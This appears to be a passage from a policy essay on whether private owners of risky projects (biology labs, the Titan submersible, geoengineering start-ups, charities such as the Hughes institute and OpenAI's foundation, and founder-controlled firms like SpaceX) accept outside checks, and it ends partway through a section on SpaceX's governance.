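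Some companies did break the rules. In 1985 Advanced Genetic Sciences, a California company, injected modified bacteria into trees on its roof before it had permission for an outdoor test. The Environmental Protection Agency fined it under a pesticide law that applied to both private and public work. Gene splicing turned out to be much safer than people at Asilomar had feared, so the lack of a disaster is only weak evidence that voluntary compliance works.

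### The gap that remains in biology

The United States has no general law on laboratory safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that federal policy generally doesn't cover privately funded research. The main exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may hold, use or transfer listed germs and toxins.

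Oversight of research can depend on who pays for it, as a 2022 case at Boston University showed. Researchers there had combined the spike protein of the coronavirus's Omicron variant with an early strain, and the resulting virus killed most of the mice they infected. When the NIH asked why nobody had told it beforehand, the university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself. It had, however, obtained approval from the city's health commission, because Boston, like Cambridge, regulates such work locally.

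President Trump tried to close the gap with an executive order of 5 May, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). It gave officials 180 days, until 1 November 2025, to develop a strategy for dangerous research done without federal money and to propose any new law they would need. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) issued a policy against "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a germ or toxin more harmful in ways that could seriously damage society. The government acknowledged in a footnote that stopping such research nationwide would take a new statute, and it left private funding for a working group to explore.

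For now, the treatment of an experiment depends on whose money is involved:

- If a federal agency would pay for it, the policy bans it.
- If private money pays for it at an institution that receives federal life-science funds, the institution must identify it and report it every year. The government "strongly encourages" the institution to have procedures for stopping it.
- If the institution receives no federal money, the government only encourages equivalent oversight, and warns that ignoring this advice may count against the institution when it applies for funding later.

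An institution that breaks the policy can lose its current funding and up to five years of future funding. That would do serious harm to a university, but it does not deter a company that does not seek grants. The 2025 order may go a little further than the policy, because it requires grant recipients to certify that they do not conduct or fund dangerous gain-of-function research. However, the wording is ambiguous and may refer only to work abroad.

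The NIH is also replacing its gene-splicing guidelines, which are still a condition of its awards (NIH, 2026). The draft rules in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) have much the same legal basis as the guidelines had in 1976, but they would cover many more kinds of dangerous material and every relevant experiment at any institution with NIH funding. The NIH asked the public how it might encourage everyone else to comply voluntarily.

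One advantage of the gap is that private laboratories can continue useful work if the government bans too much. The American Society for Microbiology, which fought the bills of the 1970s, thinks the new policy will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, says in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead. If the society is right, a statute with the same definitions would extend the mistake to every laboratory. But that is mainly a reason to write better definitions rather than exempt private laboratories, since a dangerous virus would spread just as easily from a private laboratory as from a public one.

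### Two submersibles

Private owners of deep-sea submersibles can have them assessed by a classification society, which sets technical standards for ships and checks whether vessels meet them. These societies began in eighteenth-century London, where marine insurers wanted an independent judgment of the ships they were insuring. A society reviews the design, inspects the vessel during construction, tests it and reinspects it regularly while the certificate lasts. Insurers still usually require a certificate for commercial ships, but an owner who can do without ordinary insurance can often operate without a certificate.

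Victor Vescovo, a Texan private equity investor, paid for the submersible *Limiting Factor* and had the classification society DNV GL certify it for repeated dives to the bottom of any ocean. Triton Submarines, the Florida company that built it, tested the submersible's titanium sphere to about 20% above the pressure at the deepest point on Earth. A DNV GL specialist, Jonathan Struwe, then rode in it to the bottom of the Mariana Trench. In 2019 Vescovo became the first person to reach the deepest point of all five oceans.

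Stockton Rush, who ran OceanGate, refused to have its submersible, the *Titan*, certified. OceanGate argued in 2019 that operators cause most accidents at sea and that certifying a hull does nothing to prevent those accidents. It also argued that explaining each new idea to an outside body would slow innovation. The second argument had some merit, because no classification society had an established standard for a carbon-fibre hull carrying people as deep as the *Titan* was meant to go, so certification would have required years of expensive tests.

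| | *Limiting Factor* | *Titan* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decided | Victor Vescovo | Stockton Rush |
| Pressure hull | Titanium sphere for two people | Carbon-fibre cylinder with titanium ends, for five people |
| Depth of its target | Almost 11,000 metres | About 3,800 metres |
| Outside certificate | DNV GL | None |
| Source of money | Vescovo's fortune | Investors, including Rush, and customers who often paid years ahead |
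| Outcome | Reached all five deepest points; sold in 2022 | Imploded on 18 June 2023, killing all five aboard |

The two projects are useful to compare because each was private, novel and controlled by one enthusiast who dived in his own craft. But Vescovo had far more money to spend. Triton advertised his whole system, including the support ship, for about $48 million, while NTSB (2025), the American accident investigation board's report, cites a customs estimate of about $4.2 million for the *Titan* and its launching equipment. Certification was therefore partly a sign of a rich and careful owner. But certification would probably have made a difference by itself too, since no competent classification society would have passed the *Titan*'s hull without much more testing.

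### What the Coast Guard found

The US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) blames the disaster mainly on OceanGate's engineering, testing and maintenance, and describes how Rush overrode the people who might have stopped him. He was the co-founder, chief executive, main investor, chief pilot and secretary of the board, and several employees also regarded him as the safety officer. One director, a retired Coast Guard admiral, told investigators that he had no background in marine safety when he joined the board. The investigators concluded that Rush had deliberately sidelined the board.

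OceanGate had good safety rules on paper. Its safety manual gave a mission director the power to cancel a dive and required the company to cancel one after three serious problems, or "strikes". The investigators found no dive that the company had cancelled under the three-strike rule. When the *Titan*'s weights jammed near the *Titanic* in 2021, Rush overruled the mission director because dropping the whole tray would have jeopardised later dives. Also that year, he attached the front dome with four bolts instead of 18 to save time. The bolts broke as the crew hauled the craft onto its ship, and the 3,500-pound dome fell off.

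Employees who objected tended to lose their jobs. In January 2018 the director of operations, David Lochridge, inspected the first hull and reported problems. Rush told a meeting that Lochridge's approach was "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take", and Lochridge lost his job soon afterwards. In 2019 the director of engineering refused to approve an expedition to the *Titanic*, and an inspection then found a large crack in the hull. Rush fired the director as well, and OceanGate told customers it had cancelled the expedition because of trouble with the support ship.

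The engineer's refusal shows that dissent could work even at OceanGate, because that expedition never went ahead. But each departure left fewer people able to object the next time. On the *Titan*'s eightieth dive, in July 2022, those aboard heard a loud bang near the surface, and the hull's sensors recorded a change. A director told a contractor who had passed on customers' concerns that she had a bad attitude and lacked an "explorer mindset", and OceanGate sent her home early. The company did not act on the sensor data, and the hull failed on the eighty-eighth dive.

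By then OceanGate was short of money. It had asked employees to postpone their salaries, and customers' payments went into its ordinary bank account to pay for operations. A cancelled dive could therefore leave the company owing customers a trip after it had spent their money. Rush faced more pressure from impatient customers than Vescovo, who could wait for DNV GL because he was paying for the expedition himself. The owner-control view applies better to an owner who pays for his own expedition than to one who has sold seats on it.

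Rush also benefited from rules meant to help scientists. In American waters, a submersible that takes even one paying passenger normally needs a Coast Guard inspection, but scientists on a research vessel don't count as passengers. OceanGate called its customers "mission specialists" and described them as expedition members with scientific work to do. The Coast Guard found that many did little or none. The company also towed the *Titan* from Canada into international waters and had not registered it in any country. The investigators concluded that OceanGate had used intimidation, its good reputation and allowances for science to avoid scrutiny.

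The government missed a chance to intervene. In 2018, Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which handles whistleblower cases. The agency didn't investigate promptly or coordinate properly with the Coast Guard. OceanGate sued Lochridge, and he dropped the complaint. The Coast Guard believes early action might have led the company to comply with the rules or give up its plans for the *Titanic*.

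The US Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) lists 17 recommendations, including fixing that process, restricting research status for submersibles and extending the rules to every submersible that makes scientific or commercial dives. The NTSB also criticised both the US regulations and the voluntary guidance as insufficient.

An exemption for research could still make sense when only the owner is at risk. The film director James Cameron dived alone to the bottom of the Mariana Trench in 2012 in a craft that no classification society had certified. After the *Titan* disaster, he said he would never have taken passengers that way. The law could exempt dives like Cameron's but not Rush's by treating anyone who pays for a seat as a passenger, whatever the company calls them.

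### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space, for example with tiny particles high in the atmosphere. A large programme would affect people in every country, and small experiments are politically sensitive because they might lead to one.

Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) would have released at most about two kilograms of material, such as chalk dust, from a balloon 20 kilometres up and measured how it behaved. Private donors, including Bill Gates, supported the research programme behind it. No law required an outside review, but Harvard set up an independent advisory committee in 2019, and the scientists agreed to wait for its advice.

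The team planned to test the balloon in northern Sweden in June 2021, with no particles aboard. The Saami Council, which represents the indigenous people of the region, objected that nobody had consulted them and that the technology was too dangerous to develop. In March 2021 the committee recommended postponing the flight until the team had engaged with the public in Sweden, and the Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, pulled out. SCoPEx never flew, and Harvard announced in March 2024 that the project had ended.

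This is good evidence that a privately funded team can accept a restriction that sets back its own work. It is less clear that the restriction made anybody safer, since the balloon posed almost no physical danger. Supporters of the committee would reply that it was considering where the research might lead, which the Saami Council was entitled to care about. But the team suffered badly for inviting outside scrutiny, and other researchers could reasonably conclude that they would be better off not inviting it.

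Stardust, a start-up founded in 2023 and run largely from Israel, has been much more private about its work. It is developing its own sunlight-reflecting particle and the equipment to spread and monitor it. In October 2025 it announced $60 million in new investment, led by the American climate fund Lowercarbon Capital. This brought its total to $75 million, several times what SCoPEx ever had. Stardust said it would deploy its technology only for governments, and it was then planning outdoor tests as early as April 2026. Janos Pasztor, a former United Nations official it had paid for advice, had urged it to be open about its research. But the company, like Celera, had something to sell, and it wanted patents before it published.

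Few rules apply to a company like Stardust. A 1971 American law requires people who try to modify the weather to report it to the government, but they don't need permission. Tennessee and Florida have banned geoengineering, but a company can test elsewhere. The parties to the United Nations biodiversity convention agreed in 2010 to discourage large-scale geoengineering, but the decision isn't binding and the United States is not a party. Investors may care about Stardust's reputation, but they need the company to make sales eventually.

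Governments' influence over Stardust would come mainly from being its only customers. They could refuse to buy unless it published its data and let independent scientists test the particle. They would have to be willing to refuse even after the company had spent years and a lot of money making the technology attractive. Britain has started funding its own research through a £57 million programme that includes small outdoor experiments and requires environmental assessments and local consultation before they begin. That experience should help it judge Stardust's technology.

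Local safety rules can also cover privately funded research. In 2024 University of Washington researchers, supported largely by private donors, began spraying sea salt from a ship in Alameda, California, to study whether brighter clouds could cool the Earth. The city stopped the experiment after learning about it. Its consultants found no significant risk to health, but the council voted against letting it resume. Cambridge had used similar authority to allow gene splicing with conditions. But a city may refuse harmless research because it worries about what the research could lead to elsewhere.

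### Do private owners usually behave well?

Defenders of owner control can reasonably object that Rush was an exception. Most biotechnology companies followed guidelines that did not bind them, Vescovo chose the strictest certificate available, and the SCoPEx team waited for advice it could have ignored. After the *Titan* was lost, Will Kohnen, who chaired the Marine Technology Society's committee on submersibles, said that only about ten submersibles in the world could dive that deep and that all except the *Titan* were certified.

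That record is impressive for the industry but less so for private patrons, because governments or public institutes owned most of the other nine. The companies that followed the NIH guidelines also wanted to license patents, get drugs approved and avoid legislation. Of the private cases, SCoPEx comes closest to restraint without such pressures, but its scientists still depended on Harvard's reputation. Nobody can say how common dangerous private biology research is, because laboratories without federal money haven't had to report it.

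Even if nine in ten owners behave well, the tenth can do more harm when the danger spreads to outsiders. Rush's decisions killed him and four people who had chosen to get into the *Titan*, but an equally stubborn owner of a private virus laboratory could kill people who had never heard of him. Safety rules exist largely for such owners, who are also the least likely to adopt them voluntarily.

The owners who did well dealt with somebody whose refusal would have harmed their project. DNV GL could have withheld Vescovo's certificate, and Cambridge could have closed a laboratory. Customers who understand the risks can also apply this pressure, as NASA does when it writes safety requirements into SpaceX's contracts. Most of OceanGate's customers could not judge a carbon-fibre hull. Its staff understood the dangers but needed protection from the man who employed them. A safety manual could not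 protect them, and the safety frameworks that AI labs write for themselves cannot protect staff either unless somebody outside the owner's control can enforce them.

The evidence favours the public-law view on coverage. Bargaining got most of the gene-splicing companies to comply, but it gave no leverage over Rush and has not yet closed the gap in private biology. The best rules applied to an activity regardless of who paid for it, as in Cambridge. They also left much of the work to private experts.

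The annual reports that American universities must now file on privately funded gain-of-function research would provide better evidence. If universities report almost no such research, the gap matters less than critics fear, at least at universities. Requiring the same reports from companies by law would provide more evidence. Stardust could also strengthen the case for owner control by publishing its data and accepting an outside veto over its experiments before any government requires it to.

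## When the fortune sits in a charity: Rockefeller, Hughes and OpenAI

Stockton Rush could sideline OceanGate's board partly because he was the company's main investor. Nobody owns a charity, so a founder who has given a research fortune to one ought to be easier to overrule. Supporters of owner control expect the founder's appointees to protect the charity's purpose. Supporters of public law trust those appointees to do so only if a public official can take them to court. Supporters of the bargaining view expect officials to get their way only when the charity needs something from the officials.

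American law gives few people the right to intervene in how a charity is run. A company's shareholders can vote out its directors or sue them, but a charity has no shareholders, and the people it is meant to help usually can't sue. *Harvard Law Review*'s 2025 chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that typically only a charity's directors and the state's attorney general can go to court to enforce its duties. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, can also revoke a charity's tax exemption.

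### Rockefeller's offer to Congress

In 1910 John D. Rockefeller, who had made his fortune in oil, asked Congress to charter a foundation. He soon planned to give it $100 million. A charter is the legal document that creates a corporation and sets out its powers. Any state could have granted one, but a charter from Congress carried more prestige.

Rockefeller's timing was poor, because the federal government was suing to break up his company, Standard Oil. Critics objected to the "tainted money", according to EBSCO's account. Attorney General George Wickersham, whose department was bringing the case, called the proposed foundation "an indefinite scheme for perpetuating vast wealth", according to NonProfit PRO's *Philanthropy Should Be Controversial*. HistPhil's *Philanthropy and the quest for Civic Competence* (2015) describes other opponents who worried less about the source of the money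 than that the foundation would soon be powerful enough to counter the government.

Rockefeller's advisers spent three years making concessions. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Beyond Charity* recounts that they agreed to limit the foundation's life to 100 years and to let high public officials, including the president, the chief justice and the speaker of the House, veto new trustees. The House passed a version of the bill in early 1913, but the Senate never did.

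Rockefeller then went to New York, where the legislature created the foundation that April without any of those concessions. Its stated purpose was very broad: "To promote the well-being of mankind throughout the world".

The trustees would choose their own successors. Rockefeller's son became the first president. Rockefeller himself was a trustee but never attended a meeting, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *The first meeting of the Board of Trustees is held May 22*.

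Many opponents had objected to private money tackling public problems without public oversight, but by refusing the charter, Congress got less oversight than Rockefeller had offered. Refusing was safe only if it would stop the foundation, and any state could charter it instead. The officials might never have used their veto, but it would have given people outside the founder's circle a say over trustees during his lifetime, which nobody had over Howard Hughes.

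### From the Walsh Commission to the 1969 Act

The foundation had a serious conflict of interest within a year. The Rockefellers controlled Colorado Fuel and Iron, a mining company whose workers were on strike. In April 1914 state militiamen and company guards attacked the strikers' tent camp at Ludlow, and about twenty people died, including eleven children. Rockefeller's son was a director of the company and president of the foundation. The foundation hired Mackenzie King, a former Canadian labour minister, to study industrial relations, and he also advised the company on its dispute.

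The federal Commission on Industrial Relations, under the lawyer Frank Walsh, questioned both Rockefellers about this. Its main report, in 1915, argued that the men who controlled much of American industry were extending their control to education and social services. It recommended requiring large foundations to have a federal charter that would limit their size, ban them from accumulating unspent income, and subject them to financial inspections and public reporting. Only four of the nine commissioners signed the report, Walsh and the three union representatives, and Congress did not act. But the foundation became more cautious and concentrated on less controversial work such as medicine and public health.

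Wright Patman, a Texas congressman, revived the campaign in 1962 with an investigation of 534 nonprofits. CAFE's *An Imposition on the Kindhearted American People* describes his proposal to close every tax-exempt nonprofit after 25 years. Congress never went that far, but the Tax Reform Act of 1969 set rules for private foundations, which usually get their money from one person, family or company:

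- **Self-dealing:** a foundation may not do business with its large donors, its managers or their families, even at a fair price, with exceptions such as reasonable pay.
- **Minimum spending:** it must pay out a certain amount each year, now about 5% of its investments.
- **Business holdings:** the foundation and its insiders together may not usually hold more than 20% of a company's voting shares.
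- **Disclosure:** it must publish an annual return showing its assets, its grants and the names of its large donors.

Foundations and managers who break these rules face penalty taxes. The rules do not cover public charities, which include organisations with many donors and some that do particular kinds of work, such as hospitals. This distinction has mattered to both Howard Hughes and OpenAI.

### A medical institute with one trustee

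Hughes had written a will in 1925 that called for a medical research institute, but he founded it because he was in trouble with the Air Force. He would not make important decisions or let his executives make them, and this had paralysed his company, one of the country's main defence contractors. In September 1953 the secretary of the Air Force threatened to cancel the company's contracts and gave Hughes 90 days to fix the problem (Brinkley 1986, *The Richest Foundation*).

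On the ninetieth day, 17 December, Hughes created two organisations. Hughes Aircraft took over the defence work, and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute received all of the company's shares. Hughes made himself the institute's only trustee. The Air Force was satisfied, the employees calmed down and Hughes got millions of dollars in tax deductions.

Medical research got very little. The institute began with an $18 million debt to Hughes's tool company, so for ten years most of the money it received from Hughes Aircraft went back to Hughes. The institute spent less than $45,000 on research in its first full year and less than $5 million by the end of 1963. The IRS refused it a tax exemption in 1955, calling it "merely a device for siphoning off otherwise taxable income". The agency reversed that decision in 1957, less than three months after Hughes made an interest-free loan of $205,000 to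 the brother of Richard Nixon, who was then vice president. Nobody has proved a connection, but Brinkley found no apparent reason for the reversal.

Hughes kept control of the institute and its money but left the scientists alone. The doctors who advised the institute heard nothing from him after the mid-1950s and chose the researchers themselves, so a supporter of owner control might call him an ideal patron. But in the late 1960s he tried to make the institute cover his tool company's losses, and he secretly planned to offer to move it to Las Vegas if the government would stop testing nuclear weapons nearby.

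Hughes was also determined that nobody else should gain control. *Oberly v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 1984) describes how the institute's executive committee, three men he had appointed, adopted bylaws in 1968 without telling him. One provision let them name new trustees if he died without doing so. Hughes was furious when he found out, and eventually forced two of them to resign. In 1971 his lawyer, Chester Davis, suggested a milder version of the provision and warned him that a Delaware court might otherwise have to choose his successor. Davis's memo was three pages long, and Hughes, who generally refused to read anything longer than a page, asked for a summary.

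Hughes died on 5 April 1976 without naming a successor. According to Wernick's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, the institute had by then spent about $63 million on research in 23 years, or less than $3 million a year.

### How outsiders took over

Whoever controlled the institute would also control Hughes Aircraft, which had sales of $4.4 billion by 1982. In 1978 Delaware's attorney general and William Lummis, who was administering Hughes's estate there, asked the Court of Chancery to appoint a new trustee. The executive committee responded by abolishing the position of trustee, which left its own members in charge. To do this, it relied on Davis's sentence, which had appeared in the bylaws in 1971.

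The court dismissed Lummis from the case because only the attorney general had the right to bring it. In January 1984 the judge, Grover Brown, found that Hughes had probably never approved the sentence, so the committee had no power to abolish the position of trustee and the court would have to appoint new trustees. Brown ruled reluctantly, writing that it had been "his corporation, his charity and his decision to make".

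According to Brinkley, the attorney general's office picked half of the new board and the institute the other half, and together they chose a ninth member. Bartholomew Dalton, a 30-year-old lawyer who had spent much of his career prosecuting sex crimes, was the official responsible. He read published lists of rich and influential Americans, looking for people "not intimidated by large sums of money". The court's eight appointees could serve for life, according to HHMI, so the public had a say in choosing trustees only once.

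In January 1985 the new trustees decided it was imprudent to keep the whole endowment in one company. That June they agreed to sell Hughes Aircraft to General Motors for about $5.2 billion, with $2.7 billion in cash and the rest in a special class of shares. The Los Angeles Times' *GM to Purchase Hughes Aircraft* (1985) reports that the IRS's long-running case against the institute would eventually have forced a sale anyway.

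That case was about whether the institute did enough research to count as a "medical research organisation". The status made it a public charity and so exempted it from the 1969 rules, including the limit on business holdings. Even its reforming president, Donald Fredrickson, a former head of the National Institutes of Health, insisted in The Scientist's *Donald Fredrickson* that "we're not a private foundation". The two sides settled in 1987. The institute paid the government $35 million and agreed to spend an extra $500 million over ten years, on top of 3.5% of its assets each year. Taking the sale price as its assets, that works out as:

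- basic requirement: 3.5% × $5.2 billion = $182 million a year
- extra spending: $500 million ÷ 10 = $50 million a year
- total: about $232 million a year

Wernick gives the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's operating budget for 1988 as $230 million, more than eighty times its average yearly research spending under Hughes, without adjusting for inflation. In fiscal 2025, the institute spent $847 million on medical research and had net assets of $27.6 billion (HHMI, 2025).

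The new board could also remove the person in charge. Fredrickson left in 1987 after a law firm spent six months reviewing how he had run the institute. Nobody could have conducted such a review of Hughes. Fredrickson disputed the reasons for his departure, which included rumours about his wife's role at the institute, according to Cowen's *HHMI*.

Hughes's approach has a reasonable defence. CAFE puts the assets that his tool company transferred in 1953 at $74 million, and 32 years later General Motors paid seventy times that, which is growth of about 14% a year. If careful trustees had sold the company early and spent the proceeds on research, the institute might be much smaller today. But Hughes had made no plan to turn that growth into research. If the executive committee had won in court, three people whom no outsider had chosen could have kept the company indefinitely.

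The threat of losing control seems to have changed the institute even before the ruling. Its spending rose from $4 million in 1975 to $56 million in 1983, and Brinkley reports that its officers hoped this would help sway the judge. None of the authorities had achieved a comparable change while Hughes was alive. The IRS had backed down in 1957, and Patman had attacked the institute for years without such a result. Hughes's death made reform easier because it left his office vacant, so the attorney general didn't have to prove that a living founder deserved to lose it.

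### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

Unlike Hughes's institute, OpenAI's nonprofit had a board that could legally dismiss the person in charge. On 17 November 2023 four of its six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

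*Amoral Drift* blames "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers with a large stake in a company's future profits. OpenAI's structure had kept investors from voting on its board, but the board still depended on staff and computing power that it couldn't replace. Altman's removal also put at risk a deal, valuing the company at about $86 billion, in which many employees were about to sell shares. Altman prevailed even though the board had all the legal power, which had been enough for Hughes to overrule everyone.

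*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that an outside review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety, so it should not be treated as a failed attempt to stop a dangerous model. The directors also gave employees hardly any explanation, and a board that had prepared its case might have kept more of them on its side. Even so, a board that can act only with the consent of people who stand to profit is a weak guardian of a charitable purpose.

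### What two attorneys general obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have left the nonprofit rich but without control of the business. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could have challenged this in court. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The two officials agreed that October not to object to the new structure, on conditions that included these:

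- The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety measures. It can even halt the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds.
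- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and within a year the foundation needed at least one more director who didn't either.

The foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, nearly five times the Hughes institute's net assets today. Other shareholders could easily outvote it, so the foundation's control comes from its right to choose directors.

But most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. If the company made a reckless decision, many of the people with the power to reverse it would already have approved it. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was better than the earlier proposals, but that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher,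 are the two directors who serve only on the foundation's board. Christiano joined in September 2026, shortly before the deadline, and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

Normally, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after advice from an internal group. The committee affects that decision only if it steps in and the company obeys. A halt could set off a revolt like the one in 2023, because employees and investors would lose money for every month of delay. The committee would be in a better position than the old board, because two attorneys general have put its authority in writing and could go to court to defend it.

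The attorneys general imposed conditions while the founder was still in charge, which nobody managed to do with Hughes. Their power came from charity law, and they used it at a good moment, when OpenAI needed the restructuring to raise money and some of what investors had promised depended on it. Now that the restructuring is done, the attorneys general would have to sue to enforce the terms, which is slower and less certain than withholding consent.

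### Which of the 1969 rules apply

OpenAI's nonprofit has filed its tax returns as a public charity, so the special rules for private foundations do not apply to it. The Hughes institute is also exempt from those rules, but HHMI's *Finance & Investments* explains that its status as a medical research organisation carries its own spending requirement.

| Rule for private foundations | Howard Hughes Medical Institute | OpenAI Foundation |
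| --- | --- | --- |
| No business with insiders, even at a fair price | Exempt, but insiders may not take more than a fair price | The same |
| Pay out about 5% of investments a year | Must spend 3.5% of its endowment on research | No fixed minimum |
| Hold no more than 20% of a company's votes, counting insiders' shares | Exempt; owned all of Hughes Aircraft until 1985 | Exempt; owns about 26% of OpenAI and appoints its board |
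| Publish accounts and the names of large donors | Accounts, but donors' names can stay private | The same |

The 5% spending rule for private foundations would require a foundation with $130 billion to pay out about $6.5 billion a year. OpenAI's foundation has promised an initial $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI, but has set no deadline. At that rate, it would have to spend the $25 billion in about four years.

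Applying the limit on business holdings to OpenAI's foundation could backfire. Congress wanted to stop rich families from using charities to keep control of companies, much as Hughes did, but the attorneys general wanted a charity to keep control of OpenAI so that somebody other than investors could stop a dangerous release. A 20% limit would force the foundation to sell shares and could threaten its control of the board. The limit may yet become an issue, because many public charities must regularly show that enough of their support comes from the public, and a foundation that lives on shares in one company could find this difficult. Congress could avoid the problem by writing a separate rule for charities that control AI labs, requiring minimum spending and fewer shared directors but setting no cap on ownership.

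### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's early donors, sued in 2024 to enforce its charitable purpose. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, a nine-person jury decided that he had waited too long to sue. The jury was only advisory, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted its verdict.

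OpenAI had argued that Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled on the Merits*. The case was decided on those deadlines, so the court never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. Musk said he would appeal, but the judge thought there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports, which will make it harder to overturn.

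Musk got further than Lummis, whom the Delaware court dismissed from the case before trial. But Musk owns a competing lab and would have gained from damage to OpenAI whether or not the public did. Courts have good reason to be wary of letting rivals police charities, but excluding rivals leaves enforcement to attorneys general, who have many other duties and, in OpenAI's case, had already accepted the new structure.

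### Who could overrule the founder

The evidence favours the public-law view. Hughes's chosen committee tried to keep control, and OpenAI's directors could not enforce their decision. Public officials with legal powers changed both organisations, though in Hughes's case only after 23 years of neglect. The bargaining view helps to explain when the changes came, since Rockefeller and OpenAI both offered concessions when they wanted official approval. Charity law is still an indirect way to make AI safe, because it protects the purpose of a gift. It also doesn't bind a lab with no charity in its structure.

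The best test of OpenAI's arrangement would come if the safety committee halted a model that Altman wanted to release. If the halt lasted, it would show that a charity can restrain a lab even when its staff and investors object. If the company ignored the committee, the attorneys general would have to show whether they could enforce their conditions without the power to delay a restructuring. The case for owner control would be stronger if a board chosen without any official's involvement removed a founder and stayed in place.

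## When the founder holds the votes: SpaceX, Meta and Anthropic

Two attorneys general could bargain over OpenAI because a charity controls it, but no charity controls SpaceX, Meta, Alphabet or Anthropic. Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive, but dual-class shares can let a founder control that election. Supporters of owner control accept this and trust colleagues who share the founder's mission to object when it matters. Supporters of public law want someone the founder did not choose to have the final say. On the bargaining view, a founder has to listen to anyone who supplies something the company cannot do without, regardless of who holds the votes.

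### How a tenth of the shares becomes a majority

Suppose a founder owns a fraction *b* of a company's shares, each with ten votes, and everybody else's shares have one vote each. The founder casts 10*b* votes for every 1 − *b* that the others cast, and so has a majority when:

10*b* > 1 − *b*, which means 11*b* > 1, or *b* > 1/11 ≈ 9.1%

If a founder owns a fraction *b* of a company, all in ten-vote shares, and everyone else holds one-vote shares, the founder has 10*b* ÷ (1 + 9*b*) of the votes. *Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* reports that Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta and has 60% of the votes; the formula gives 59.9%. For Musk's 45% of SpaceX, it gives 89%, which is higher than the 82.4% in SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, mainly because part of his stake carries only one vote a share. In May, investingLive (2026) put his holdings at 12.3% of the one-vote shares and 93.6%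 of the ten-vote shares.

Alphabet has a third class of stock with no votes. It can use those shares to pay employees and buy other companies without diluting the voting power of Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who each have roughly a quarter of the votes. Neither founder can win a vote alone, so outside shareholders would decide if the two disagreed.

| Company | Founders' part of the stock | Founders' part of the votes | Who chooses most directors | What would end the founders' control |
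| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX | About 45% | About 82% | Musk | Musk losing his majority of the ten-vote shares |
| Meta | About 13% | About 60% | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg selling down to about 9% |
| Alphabet | A minority | About half | Page and Brin, if they agree | A disagreement, or further sales |
| Anthropic | About a tenth | Just over half | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Fewer than three founders remaining for 90 days |

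### SpaceX after its listing

Musk has enough votes to win any ordinary shareholder vote, but SpaceX gave him further protection. Under SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the holders of ten-vote shares elect a majority of the board by themselves. CII pointed out in June that they keep this right, which covers 51% of the directors, as long as a single ten-vote share exists. The 9.1% threshold therefore doesn't limit Musk's hold on the board, since in principle he could sell nearly all his shares and still choose most of the directors.

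Only the holders of SpaceX's ten-vote shares can remove Elon Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. Lucian Bebchuk, who studies corporate governance at Harvard Law School, calls this uncommon in the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. Usually a board can dismiss the chief executive, and a controlling founder has to replace the board to reverse the decision. SpaceX's directors lack this useful check. Under the usual arrangement, directors could suspend a founder who was seriously ill or had lied to them, and he would have to overturn their decision in public.

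SpaceX is also a controlled company, meaning a listed company in which one holder or group has most of the votes. Nasdaq normally requires that most directors be independent of management, and that independent directors set executives' pay and nominate new directors. Controlled companies may opt out of those rules, and SpaceX has done so.

Shareholders who can't win a vote can normally sue. But SpaceX's bylaws send most disputes with the company, its directors or Musk to private arbitration, with no jury, and bar investors from combining their claims in a class action (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). An investor who has lost a few thousand dollars will rarely find it worthwhile to bring a case alone. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, had only recently allowed companies to list with such bylaws.

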